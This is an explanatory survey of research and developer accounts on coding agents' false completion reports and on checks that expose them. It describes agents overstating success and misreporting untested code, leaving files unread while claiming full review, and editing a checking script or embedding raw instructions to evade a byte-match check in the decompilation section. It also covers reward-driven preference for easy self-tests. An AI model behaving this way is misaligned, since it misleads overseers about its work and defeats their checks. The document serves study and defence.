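After building an agent from scratch, a coding agent usually wrote a final report. Wang and colleagues checked 42 of these reports against the record of the coding agent's actions and the feedback it received. If the agent it built failed on the unseen cases, they didn't count that alone against the report, because the coding agent couldn't have known about the failure.

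The builder's own record contradicted 6 of the 23 reports that said the work was complete. In 4 of those 6, the builder reported that code worked or had passed its checks, although it had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that the final version of its program produced the required output for both examples, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. An earlier version may well have passed, but the agent then edited the file and described the old result as if it applied to the new code.

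This count is much narrower than a count of every claim that turns out to be wrong. By that broader measure, *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) found that 31% of the requirements agents reported as completed failed their tests.

In the optimisation tasks, the record contradicted 3 of the 17 reports that claimed completion. Across both kinds of task, 21 reports described the work as failed or partly unfinished, and the record contradicted none of them.

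## What agents report after real work

A benchmark can compare an agent's closing message with the results of hidden tests. Developers who give agents real work have no hidden tests, but they do have the session record, which includes the commands the agent ran and their output. Researchers have used such records to check whether agents had grounds for what they reported.

The accuracy of an agent's report is separate from whether the software works. An agent can accurately report that its software passed its own tests when that software fails in production, or it can deliver working software but misreport what it did.

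### Claims that users caught

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to log and publish with their open-source projects. They call a claim unfaithful if it contradicts the agent's records or goes beyond what those records support.

One analysis of the kinds of false claims agents make started with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. It included only the cases where a user objected to a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. This left 395 claims, 339 of which had records complete enough to establish what was wrong.

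| Problem | Claims | Share of the 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", although some of the page's form controls still had the old text boxes |
| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 open to-do items, but there were 10 |
| Faulty explanation | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating it |
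| Evidence from the wrong place | 28 | 8.3% | The agent reported the new version as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had more than one problem.

Agents overstated their success in three main ways. In 110 claims, the agent had not done part of the job. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed.

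In 71 claims, the software failed under a condition that the agent said it handled. One agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Its two tests of the indexes passed, and it reported "All tasks complete". But its code skipped the indexes on any table that already had a composite key (a key made up of several columns).

In 56 claims, the agent took a real but limited step as proof that the whole thing worked. One of these, a false green, involved a plugin for the coding agent OpenCode. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested its start-up code alone, with a mock client in place of OpenCode's actual services. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally", without hanging. The user tried it immediately, and it hung.

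Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have given the 19-millisecond result, mentioned the mock client and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

The 69.3% is a share of the false claims that users noticed and agents admitted. It may overestimate the share among all false claims, because a user notices a hanging plugin within seconds but may never find out that an explanation was wrong.

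Sorting out a false claim took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These times exclude the pauses in which users read the agent's replies and tried the software themselves.

### How many reports contain a false claim

The researchers estimated how common unfaithful claims are from a separate sample. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 usable reports. One researcher compared every report with the record of the work before it, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

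The study's rate over reports and its breakdown of false claims come from different samples, so multiplying 37.2% by 69.3% would not give the share of reports that overstate success.

Yang and colleagues caution that the 37.2% describes the reports they sampled, not the whole collection. It could be too low, because claims that couldn't be confirmed or refuted from the records did not count as unfaithful, and abandoned sessions may have left no log. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, so the rate at companies may differ. The count also includes any false claim, however minor, such as a miscounted to-do list.

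Individual claims were more reliable than whole reports, because each report had about six checkable claims and any of them could be false. About 484 of 2,356 claims (21%) were unfaithful, a count calculated from the published accuracy figures.

### A detector for unsupported claims

The researchers also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the record of the work that preceded it. Its instructions draw on the categories in the table above. It picks out the claims it can check, judges each one and cites the evidence. It doesn't see the user's later complaints. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

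| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 (87.0%) | 289 (59.7%) |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake, out of 1,872 | 42 (2.2%) | 78 (4.2%) |
| Flags that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector's advantage on this measure has a 95% confidence interval of 9.7 to 15.5 points. Of the 1,893 claims it didn't flag, 63 (3.3%) were unfaithful.

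In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the false claim, which the simple request missed. FaithDetector was too strict about another report, in which an agent wrote that an installation command had created a file. The record showed that the file was absent before the command and that the command succeeded. The command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

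The accuracy figures cover only the claims the researchers identified and could settle, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements may share errors with the detector. FaithDetector also can't run the software. It could have flagged the agent's assurance about the plugin, since the test's use of a mock client was visible in the record. But it would have no reason to flag an accurate report of ten signups on SQLite.

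### Files that agents never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether agents had read the files they were supposed to review. Twelve models reviewed sets of files such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. A file counted as opened if a single line found only in that file reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

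The agent's report misled the reader in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In 52.8% of incomplete runs the report falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in 66%, although the instructions had asked agents to describe the scope of their review.

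Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the faults that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. But the researchers designed demanding reviews, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The agents also had nothing to build or run.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Developers who run the models in a different agent program may need to add similar instructions.

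### Passing locally and failing in continuous integration

Developers' own accounts give more detail about what an agent built, what it checked and why the check missed the fault. A single well-documented case can establish that a failure happens, but even a large collection can't show how often, because people tend to write about projects that went wrong in an interesting way, rarely count the tasks that went well, and can't report failures that nobody noticed.

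In *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact* (Holloran, 2026), a web developer describes what he learned from five months of running a group of coding agents. One day, two of them reorganised the settings file for a project's continuous integration, and both reported that the tests passed. Both changes failed in continuous integration within minutes, because the agents had renamed a job and some of the project's tests check the job names in that file. When Holloran asked the first agent how it had verified the tests, it said it had read only the end of the output.

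Holloran blames most of the other false greens on agents that honestly reported the results of the wrong checks. Some ran the project's style check, while continuous integration ran a stricter one that also checks for duplicated code. In one batch of work, two of seven pull requests failed for this reason. Another agent's tests all passed, but continuous integration also checked types and found a mock with the wrong type.

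Another failure appeared only when the hosting service built the website for production. A reference from one file to another worked in the tests and on the development server because both read the source files in their original locations. The production build rearranged the files, which broke the reference.

In another case, all 3,933 tests passed on a machine with version 24 of Node, the program that runs the project's JavaScript, but one of them failed twice in continuous integration. The project specifies version 26. The cause was a bug in happy-dom, a simulated browser for tests. After a website deletes a cookie (a small piece of data stored by the site), happy-dom still returns it if the program reads it within the same millisecond. Version 26 ran fast enough for that to happen, so the failed test was not evidence of a fault in the website.

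Holloran now requires his agents to run the same commands as continuous integration and to paste the test program's summary line into their reports. The summary line makes it harder for an agent to report success after skimming the output. But it wouldn't have exposed the difference between Node versions, because the agent could truthfully have pasted a line showing 3,933 passes. Only the first requirement addresses that difference. Holloran gives no failure counts from before and after the changes, so it isn't clear how much they helped.

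He thinks the misleading reports were "lossy summaries" rather than deception. That explanation fits the agents that ran the wrong checks. For the agent that read only the end of the output, the evidence is its own account, which is also an unverified report.

A pass in continuous integration can go out of date too. One of Holloran's pull requests passed at 03:13 and failed at 03:20 with no change to the code, because somebody had published a security warning about a package between the two runs.

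### A joint signature made with one key

Mann's *The Agentic Harness Problem* describes an animated program that demonstrates threshold signing, in which two people each hold part of a key and must both take part to sign a message. He gave a team of agents a detailed specification for the program. Its package page, DisplaceTech's *TSS Ceremony* (2026), dates version 0.1.0 to 18 March 2026, so the agents probably used models that now have successors.

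The agents delivered correct cryptographic components, clean code and many tests. But the seven scenes meant to show the signing were only placeholders. Two later scenes were finished, but the program never displayed them because it treated them as placeholders too.

The signing function used only the first person's private key, so it produced a signature that was valid for that person's public key but not for the joint key. The program therefore failed to demonstrate what makes threshold signing different from ordinary signing.

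The tests passed because they "were written against the broken behavior", Mann writes. Their expected result came from the code, as it did in the signup agent's tests for duplicate addresses. A comment in the code described the signing as "simplified", so an agent had disclosed the shortcut, but only to someone reading the code.

Mann blames his process more than the agents. He had no check that every part of the specification was finished, and the tests covered components separately. He has since added requirements that tests can check, including that the signature must match the joint public key. An agent can still write a bad test for that requirement, but it can no longer decide which key is correct. A stage no longer counts as complete if it contains placeholders.

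### A compiler that needed the right version of GCC

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes a much larger project. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code written in the C language into a form a computer can run. They produced about 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. Carlini reports that the compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

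Most of the checks on the new compiler came from Carlini rather than the agents. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment, finding established test suites and writing build scripts for open-source projects. For the kernel, he used GCC, the standard open-source compiler, as a known-good reference. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, so if the kernel failed, the fault was probably in the files the new compiler had compiled. The new compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites.

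Within hours of the release, a user reported that the first example in the project's instructions, a program that prints one line, did not compile. According to *Fix #1* (2026), a repair proposed by the GitHub user figitaki, the example needs stddef.h, a file that comes with GCC, and the compiler looked for it in a fixed list of folders for GCC versions 10 to 14. Recent Linux systems have version 15 or later. The agents' containers presumably had a version on the list, in which case no test there could have revealed the problem.

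The repair adds folders for versions 15 and 16, so version 17 could cause the same failure. Figitaki acknowledges that detecting the installed version would be more robust. A review written with Claude Code approved the change and said "No tests needed". Other users then pointed out systems that the longer list still didn't cover, including one that keeps GCC in a folder with a different name.

The compiler did work on some other machines. In *Evaluating Claude C Compiler* (2026), a tester built it on Google's cloud service and compared it with GCC in a series of tests. In *CCC vs GCC* (2026), another tester used it on Debian Linux with GCC 14.2, which is on the original list. It compiled all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but the last step, joining them into one program, failed with about 40,784 errors. That test relied on the new compiler's own assembler, the part that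 produces the final machine code. Carlini had already called the assembler "somewhat buggy" and had used GCC's for his demonstration, so the result doesn't contradict his.

The same tester compiled SQLite with both compilers. The two versions gave the same query results, but the new compiler's version took 2 hours and 6 minutes to run a set of operations that GCC's version, compiled without optimisations, finished in 10.3 seconds. One query accounted for almost all of the difference, taking 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047.

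The query's 158,000-fold slowdown suggests that the new version carried out far more steps, perhaps because the compiler had introduced a fault into SQLite. A test that compares only the answers would miss such a fault. The tester suggests instead that each step was several times slower and that this added up over a billion steps, but if every step takes four times as long, the whole query takes only four times as long.

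The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that the compiler handles many unusual features of C correctly but accepts many invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice in the same place. The article attributes this to training data made up of valid programs. The project's tests may also have contributed. According to the project's instructions (Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*), each end-to-end test compiles a program, runs it and compares the output with the expected output, so a test in that format can't require the compiler to reject a program.

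Carlini had warned users about problems like these in the only human-written paragraph of the instructions. He advises against using the code and says that nobody has validated it and that the documentation may contain false claims. Claude wrote the rest, including the statement that the compiler "works as a drop-in GCC replacement", but Carlini's article describes it as "not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler".

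## Checks that expose a misleading pass

Different causes of a misleading pass require different checks. Running the tests on a clean machine exposes a missing package but not a wrong expected result. Tests that catch every deliberately introduced fault may still be running on the wrong database.

### Set-ups that work only on the agent's machine

A clean rebuild exposes packages, files and settings that exist only in the agent's container. A developer or a continuous integration service copies the project's saved files to a new container, installs only what the project lists, and runs the tests there. If the signup agent left email-validator off the list, the program stops with an error. A rebuild usually takes minutes and needs no language model.

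A clean rebuild also catches programs that don't run because of faulty code, which was far more common than missing declarations in the projects that Vangala and colleagues tested. The check becomes less reliable the more the new container differs from the target. Holloran's tests passed on Node 24, and they would probably have passed in a clean container with Node 24 too.

Some set-ups involve more than a list of packages. An agent may have set a variable, created a temporary file or run a build command an hour before its last test. Independent replay repeats those steps somewhere else. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, describe a detailed version, which they use to collect real bugs from the history of Python projects. For each bug they start with the change that seems to have introduced it, the change that fixed it, and the tests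 that developers edited as part of the fix. The procedure then has seven steps:

1. An agent copies those tests into the buggy version, installs what they need and runs them. It may adapt helper files and test data, but not the program or the tests' inputs and expected results.
2. A second model reads the record of the agent's actions and rejects the run if the agent broke these rules.
3. A replay program extracts from the record every command that changed the environment, in the original order, along with the temporary files and settings it needed.
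4. It starts a fresh container from the original code, repeats the commands, and applies the changes to the test files separately.
5. It compares the agent's final report with the record to find the test command behind the reported result, and runs that command. If a package is missing, it installs the version the agent had and tries again, without editing the program.
6. An agent sets up the fixed version in its own environment, where it may not change the program or the tests. The same review and replay follow.
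7. Another model compares the results test by test. It keeps a test only if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one for a reason that the code changes explain.

Of 522 candidate bugs, 394 ran on both versions and 172 passed every step.

| Why the procedure rejected a candidate | Candidates |
|---|---|
| The tests did not fail on the buggy version | 141 |
| An agent edited the program, bypassed tests or misreported results | 64 |
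| The set-up, test run or replay was incomplete | 62 |
| The tests failed on the fixed version | 48 |
| The evidence did not connect the failure to the two changes | 35 |

The 33% success rate is a poor measure of replay itself, because many candidates never had the expected difference between versions. The 62 incomplete cases include set-ups that agents had reported as failed, so how many failures only replay exposed is unknown. Model fees averaged $1.01 per accepted bug, not counting rejected candidates, and went mostly to the models that reviewed the agents' work.

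Replay repeats the agent's choices, including bad ones, so it would install SQLite for the signup service again. A developer also can't use step 5 to check whether the project's package list is complete, because the replay program would install email-validator from the agent's record even though the list omits it.

### Stand-ins that behave unlike the real service

To write a contract test for the signup service, a developer lists each call the program makes to the mail provider and the expected reply, such as an acceptance for a valid address and a particular error for a malformed one. The test sends these calls to both the stub and a test account with the provider. If the replies differ in status, fields or type of error, the stub is wrong. A call to an invented function such as "send_bulk" would fail the first time the test ran against the provider's software.

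Calling the real service requires a network connection and a key, which the agent usually lacks, so the contract test has to run elsewhere, for example in continuous integration. The test can also be slow, cost money or fail because the provider is down. A team might therefore run it once a day instead of after every change. The test covers only the calls on the list, and it can't easily make the provider time out. A provider's test account may also accept things that its live service rejects.

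As an alternative, an agent can test offline against recorded responses. A recording tool sits between the program and the real service, saves each request and reply, and later returns the saved replies during tests. The return values then come from the service instead of the agent's guesses. Agents got return values wrong more often than anything else in the stubs that Ning and colleagues examined. For example, a recording of real market data would probably have included missing values, which one agent's made-up series of ones lacked.

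Recordings go out of date when the service changes, and they contain only what happened during recording, which may not include a time-out or a rejected message. Someone also has to remove customers' details and access keys before giving the recordings to an agent. Ning and colleagues cut off the network and removed the dependencies' code, so their experiment doesn't show how many faulty stubs either method would catch.

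A company can record its visitors' requests as well as its providers' replies. A month of real referring links would be a much harder test for the signup service than the ten tidy test users the agent created.

### Tests that cannot fail

When an agent fixes a bug, its new test should fail on the old code. Running it there takes one command, and a pass means the test doesn't detect the bug. One bug that Shi and colleagues collected is in Checkmk, a program that monitors computer networks. A change had replaced "no value" with an empty list, and Checkmk then reported some links as down when it should have judged them by their traffic. Only one of the five tests that came with the fix failed on the old code.

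For 141 of the 522 candidates, none of the tests failed on the buggy version, even though developers had edited them as part of a fix. Some of the tests may have covered other behaviour, and developers may have named the wrong change as the cause of the bug in some commit messages.

Shi and colleagues also gave agents a description of the correct behaviour for each of 83 bugs and asked them to write tests. A set of tests counted as successful if at least one failed on the faulty version, all passed on a repaired one, and a second run gave the same results. Qwen3.8-27B, running in Codex, succeeded on 64 bugs (77%). Averaged over ten models, several of them small, each of the three agent programs succeeded just under half the time.

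Checking that a test fails on the old code is less useful for new features. A test that calls a new signup function fails on the old code because the function isn't there, whatever result the test expects. Shi and colleagues exclude import errors for this reason.

Mutation testing works for new features too. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" or deleting a call, and runs the tests. If a test fails, it has "killed" the altered program, which is called a mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has survived, and a real fault like it could go unnoticed. The mutation score is

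killed mutants / (killed mutants + surviving mutants)

and leaves out mutants that behave exactly like the original. The ablation that exposed unused code in the table experiment was an unusually large mutation, since it emptied a whole method.

The main drawback of mutation testing is the computing time it takes. If the tests take 30 seconds, running them on 200 mutants one after another takes 100 minutes. A team can reduce this time by mutating only the lines an agent has changed.

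Tests with a high score can still have important gaps. In the experiment by Sion and April, the builder's tests killed a median of 95% of routine mutants but detected only 85% of the faults designed to be realistic. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, made the mutants harder to detect by showing a language model the task, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asking for a fault that those tests would miss. On two sets of short programming problems, 88% and 79% of the resulting mutants passed the existing tests but failed a more thorough check. Each of these mutants shows a specific gap in the existing tests. A team without a more thorough check would have to decide whether each mutant is really a fault.

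### Expected results that are wrong

Mutation testing does not check whether a test's expected result is right. The signup agent wrote a test requiring Ana@example.com and ana@example.com to have separate accounts. If a mutant treated both addresses as one account, the test would fail and the mutation score would rise, even though the company wanted that behavior.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in short Python programs written by five models. Of the 233,300 programs, 73,785 were faulty. The researchers kept 6,066 of the faults that were hardest to expose and, for each one, selected model-written tests until they matched the mutation score of the full set available. The selected tests triggered 32% of the faults, meaning that an input made the faulty program behave differently from the correct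 one, but they detected only 1 to 2%. For most of the faults that were triggered but not detected, the test ran the faulty behaviour and accepted it.

Selecting tests by how much of the code they ran gave similar results. The researchers then had a model write new expected results from the task description without seeing the code, which raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average. The percentages would be much higher for ordinary faults, since the researchers had discarded the easy ones. They also used mostly small models.

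A test with a wrong expected result can also hinder a later repair. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examined tests that models wrote for three projects containing deliberate faults, including the scientific library SciPy. In the three projects, 17%, 8% and 17% of the results came from tests that passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2 to 5% came from tests that exposed the fault. A developer who fixed one of these faults would see tests fail and might undo the fix.

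The remedy is to take the expected results from somewhere else, for example from a model given the written requirements in a fresh conversation, without the code. Sion and April deliberately left some of their requirements vague, including what it means to ignore capitals in non-English alphabets. The model in the fresh conversation flagged that question in 4 of 5 runs, while the builder never did. In the signup example, a similar question would have revealed the misunderstanding about Ana's address before anyone wrote a test.

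Using a fresh reader both before and after it saw the code took about 126,000 tokens per service and produced false alarms. Only 0.7% of its tests were wrong, but each program had to pass dozens of tests. Even after the researchers corrected a fault in their own test program, the full set of tests would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs, so someone has to read the disputed tests rather than let them block a release automatically. Using a different company's model as the reader didn't help, though that model may just have been weaker.

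### Rebuilding a game from the finished program

An existing program can also supply the expected results. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes a three-month project to decompile a first-person shooter, that is, to reconstruct readable source code from the finished program. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009).

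In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They reconstructed about 80% of the game, which started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The team took this as a sign of good work, but the code was "semantically wrong". Agents had used the wrong data types, invented some logic and left other logic out. They also replaced simple memory reads with table lookups that were orders of magnitude slower.

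The reviewing agent had the original game but no rule for what counted as matching it. The team also wanted to modernise the code, so some differences were intentional. When an agent explained a difference in a comment, the reviewer tended to accept the explanation without checking the original.

CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (2026), a secondhand summary of Heumann's article, reports that the team then added an automatic check. It compiled each function with the original tools and compared the result with the game byte for byte, allowing for addresses that had legitimately moved. Some agents tried to get around the check by writing machine instructions directly into the source code or by editing the checking script to skip their functions. The team moved the check to continuous integration and added a safeguard that detects changes to the script.

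By October 2026, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched exactly, according to Tom's Hardware. There is no comparable figure from before the check, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Functions that don't match exactly aren't necessarily wrong, because a compiler can produce different bytes for code that behaves identically. Exact matching is slow and frustrating for this reason, and it also requires the original compiler. *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* describes a similar system in which human maintainers still enforce rules on style and legality, which a perfect match doesn't check.

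Most teams need the new version to behave like the old one, but don't need it to match byte for byte. When they run both versions on the same inputs, they should start from identical data and compare the stored rows and any messages sent as well as the replies. This comparison can't check features the old version lacked.

### Conditions that nobody thought to test

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users, watches for problems, and increases the share if none appear. If errors rise, it returns everyone to the old version. This is the only check described here that runs the new version in the target environment, with real data and users.

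The first stage has to be large enough to include the rare case. Suppose one visitor in 1,000 arrives at the signup page through a link longer than 255 characters. The chance that at least one of *n* visitors does so is

1 − 0.999^*n*

With 500 visitors, the chance is 39%. With 3,000, it is 95%.

A staged release is a poor first test for software that could charge a card twice or delete data, because some real users will encounter any fault. A release to 1% of users also doesn't show whether the program can handle all of them. Monitoring catches only what somebody decided to measure. A rejected database entry appears in the error log, but a welcome message sent to the wrong person may not.

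Sion and April suggest turning each production incident into a new requirement that later versions must meet. They didn't test this part of their proposal, and their experiment had no live users.

### Written rules for agents

Many teams put a file of instructions in the project for coding agents to read before they start. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file of this kind on twenty small web applications, each with a three-step task and hidden tests. Claude Code worked on all twenty, and three other agents worked on about twelve each. All four agents did the tasks with no file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length, giving 504 valid steps in total. The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed at the end of each task.

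| | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex did worse because two rules conflicted. Agents had to do exactly what the task asked, but they also had to require a special key with any request a user might send twice, so that a repeat would have no effect. Codex required the key where the task had not mentioned one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so their requests failed there, while the tests Codex had added passed. Its score fell on 6 of its 12 applications, to below half on 4 of them.

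In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Dhuri confirmed all 11 by reading the messages and found no such case for any other agent in these tasks. The 11 steps come from only four applications, because later steps inherited the first mistake.

Dhuri calls these reports over-claims, but they did not misstate the results of the agent's own tests, and the first message in each of the four applications disclosed the new requirement. Codex's interpretation was also defensible, because the rules file told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Still, the case shows how an instruction meant to improve the code can add the same unwanted requirement to both the code and its tests.

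Claude Code and Codex ran the tests before their final message in all 288 of their steps. They did so with and without the rules file, so the file does not explain the behavior. Running the tests also did not show that the work was correct, since the 288 steps include all 11 over-claims.

Dhuri found no clear tampering with tests. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and no agent's version of the tests passed while the project's original tests failed. But agents removed 101 lines of assertions from existing tests across 45 of the 504 steps. Some removals may have been proper updates, since the tasks changed what the applications did.

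The study also tested whether agents would use forbidden parts of a mock service, with a filter in place to block any attempt. Agents tried in 3 of 45 steps without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it, too few to show whether the file had an effect. The filter stopped every attempt, and it did not depend on agents following the rules.

Heumann's team also relied on written rules, which its agents reread every hour. He found that this kept the agents focused, but it did not make the first month's code correct. In Matter's experiment, 15 of 24 runs produced a fake package even after the instructions had forbidden it. A rule such as "test on PostgreSQL" is therefore worth writing, but it is safer to have continuous integration run those tests and reject any change that fails.

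### Checking the signup service

Suppose the signup agent's finished work has the five problems in the table, and all its self-tests pass.

| Problem | What exposes it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| email-validator is not on the package list | A clean rebuild | Rerunning the tests in the agent's container |
| The program crashes when the mail provider rejects a message | A contract test that includes a rejection, followed by a corrected stub | A clean rebuild with the old stub |
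| No test checks who receives the welcome message | A mutant that sends it to the wrong address | A contract test of the provider's replies |
| PostgreSQL rejects a 300-character link | Recorded links, tested on PostgreSQL | Recorded links on SQLite, or ten tidy users on PostgreSQL |
| Ana@example.com and ana@example.com get separate accounts | A question from a fresh reader, or an example from the company | Mutation testing and a clean rebuild |

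The company can start with the clean rebuild, which fails immediately because email-validator is missing. After adding the package to the dependency list, it replaces SQLite with the version of PostgreSQL used in production. The checks still pass with the ten tidy users, but the recorded links produce the error about the 255-character limit. The company can then decide whether to widen the column or shorten the links.

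Next, the contract test shows that the real mail provider sometimes rejects a message, which the stub never does. Once the stub can return the same rejection, the agent's code crashes in the test. A mutant that sends mail to the wrong recipient still passes the tests, so the company adds an assertion that checks the recipient's address.

These checks would all miss Ana's two accounts. There is no older signup service to compare with, and the agent's own test requires the wrong result. A staged release might not reveal the problem either, because both signups succeed without logging an error. Unless someone asks what "the same e-mail address" means, the company may find out only when Ana requests a password reset and the service can't find her account.

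## Training signals that encourage or discourage it

A company can check an agent's finished work, but the developer of the underlying model can also influence how the agent works through training. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a verifier script scores the result, and the training program adjusts the model to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the model attempts the signup service eight times, and three attempts score 1 and five score 0, for an average of 0.375. In a common version of the method, the training program makes the actions in each successful attempt more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.375, and the actions in each failed attempt less likely, in proportion to 0.375. The score covers the whole attempt, so the decision to install SQLite gets as much credit as the code that stores the e-mail address.

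### How a reward for passing tests could favour easy stand-ins

Suppose an attempt scores 1 if the agent's own tests pass. The agent tests half of its attempts on SQLite with ten users whose data is clean, and the other half on PostgreSQL with real referring links. The SQLite tests pass 90% of the time. The PostgreSQL tests pass only 60% of the time, because they expose faults that the agent can't always fix before its time runs out. The developer trains the model to imitate the attempts that pass, so 60% of the training examples use SQLite. If the model copies that mix and the developer repeats the process, SQLite's share keeps growing.

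Suppose the finished service really works in 30% of the SQLite attempts and 55% of the PostgreSQL attempts. If the developer instead scores the attempts with hidden tests on PostgreSQL, the share of attempts that use SQLite shrinks.

| Rounds of training | SQLite's share, scored by the agent's own tests | SQLite's share, scored by hidden tests on PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 35% |
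| 2 | 69% | 23% |
| 5 | 88% | 5% |

Training can encourage an agent to test on SQLite instead of PostgreSQL even if nobody tells it which database to use and the developer doesn't reward its self-tests directly. If the hidden tests also run on SQLite, time spent on PostgreSQL earns no extra reward. If a language model scores the agent's final message and prefers messages that report passing tests, the agent can raise its score by choosing tests that pass easily.

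Rewards like these might help explain why all fourteen models in OWE-Bench overestimated their hidden scores. But Cole and colleagues compared finished models and did not vary how developers had trained them, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

### Scoring with tests and environments the agent did not make

When hidden tests determine the reward, an agent gains nothing directly by writing itself an easy test, and its own tests raise its score only if they lead to better code. In the most relevant result, from SWE-Universe, a Qwen model gained more than 10 points on SWE-bench Verified after training on attempts that had passed another agent's verifier scripts. The comparison is with the same model before training, so it doesn't show what training on attempts that passed the agents' own tests would have achieved.

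A mistake in the hidden tests does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because the model learns from it. A model trained on tasks like the broken ones OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro would lose reward for correct work and might learn to guess at unstated requirements.

Agents also gradually adapt to hidden tests during training, even though they can't read them, because habits that pass the tests are rewarded over thousands of attempts. If the tests for a table library only operate a demo, as in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, training could teach an agent to put all the working code in the demo. A developer can check for this with a second set of tests, of a different kind, that never contributes to the reward.

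Some of the precautions Cole and colleagues took with their benchmark would also suit a training reward. They told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the intended work, and in some trials gave them the verifier's source code. They also confirmed that a missing submission got the lowest score and that the unchanged starting solution got its expected score.

Models that write better code don't necessarily write more informative self-tests. In FeatureArc, the most successful model's self-tests were almost uninformative. If two agents write equally good code, a score based only on hidden tests gives them the same reward, even if one reports "all tests pass" and the other reports that it could not try PostgreSQL.

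### Rejecting attempts that never ran the code

A developer can filter out of the training data any attempt in which the agent's check only searched the source text instead of running the code. The Qwen team credits this step for how rarely its SWE-Universe builder wrote such checks. But the filter doesn't catch checks that run the code without testing anything useful, so training on the remaining attempts could teach an agent to run the program once and ignore the output.

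Running code during training is expensive, because every attempt needs its own container and a large training run may need hundreds at a time. Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025), in *PIPer*, therefore tried reinforcement learning on environment set-up without running the scripts. Their model, the small Qwen3-8B, read a description of a Python project and wrote an installation script in a single attempt. GPT-4.1 then predicted what would happen if the script ran and how many missing packages EnvBench's import scan would find. The reward was

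- −1 if the model produced no script;
- 0 if GPT-4.1 predicted that the script would stop with an error;
- otherwise 1 − *n*/100, but never below 0, where *n* is the predicted number of import problems.

A script with ten predicted problems would therefore earn 0.9, although EnvBench would count it as a failure.

The researchers based GPT-4.1's instructions on a study of scripts that GPT-4o had written for 40 projects. The most common fault, in 25% of the projects, was failing to install packages that the code used but the project's own files did not list.

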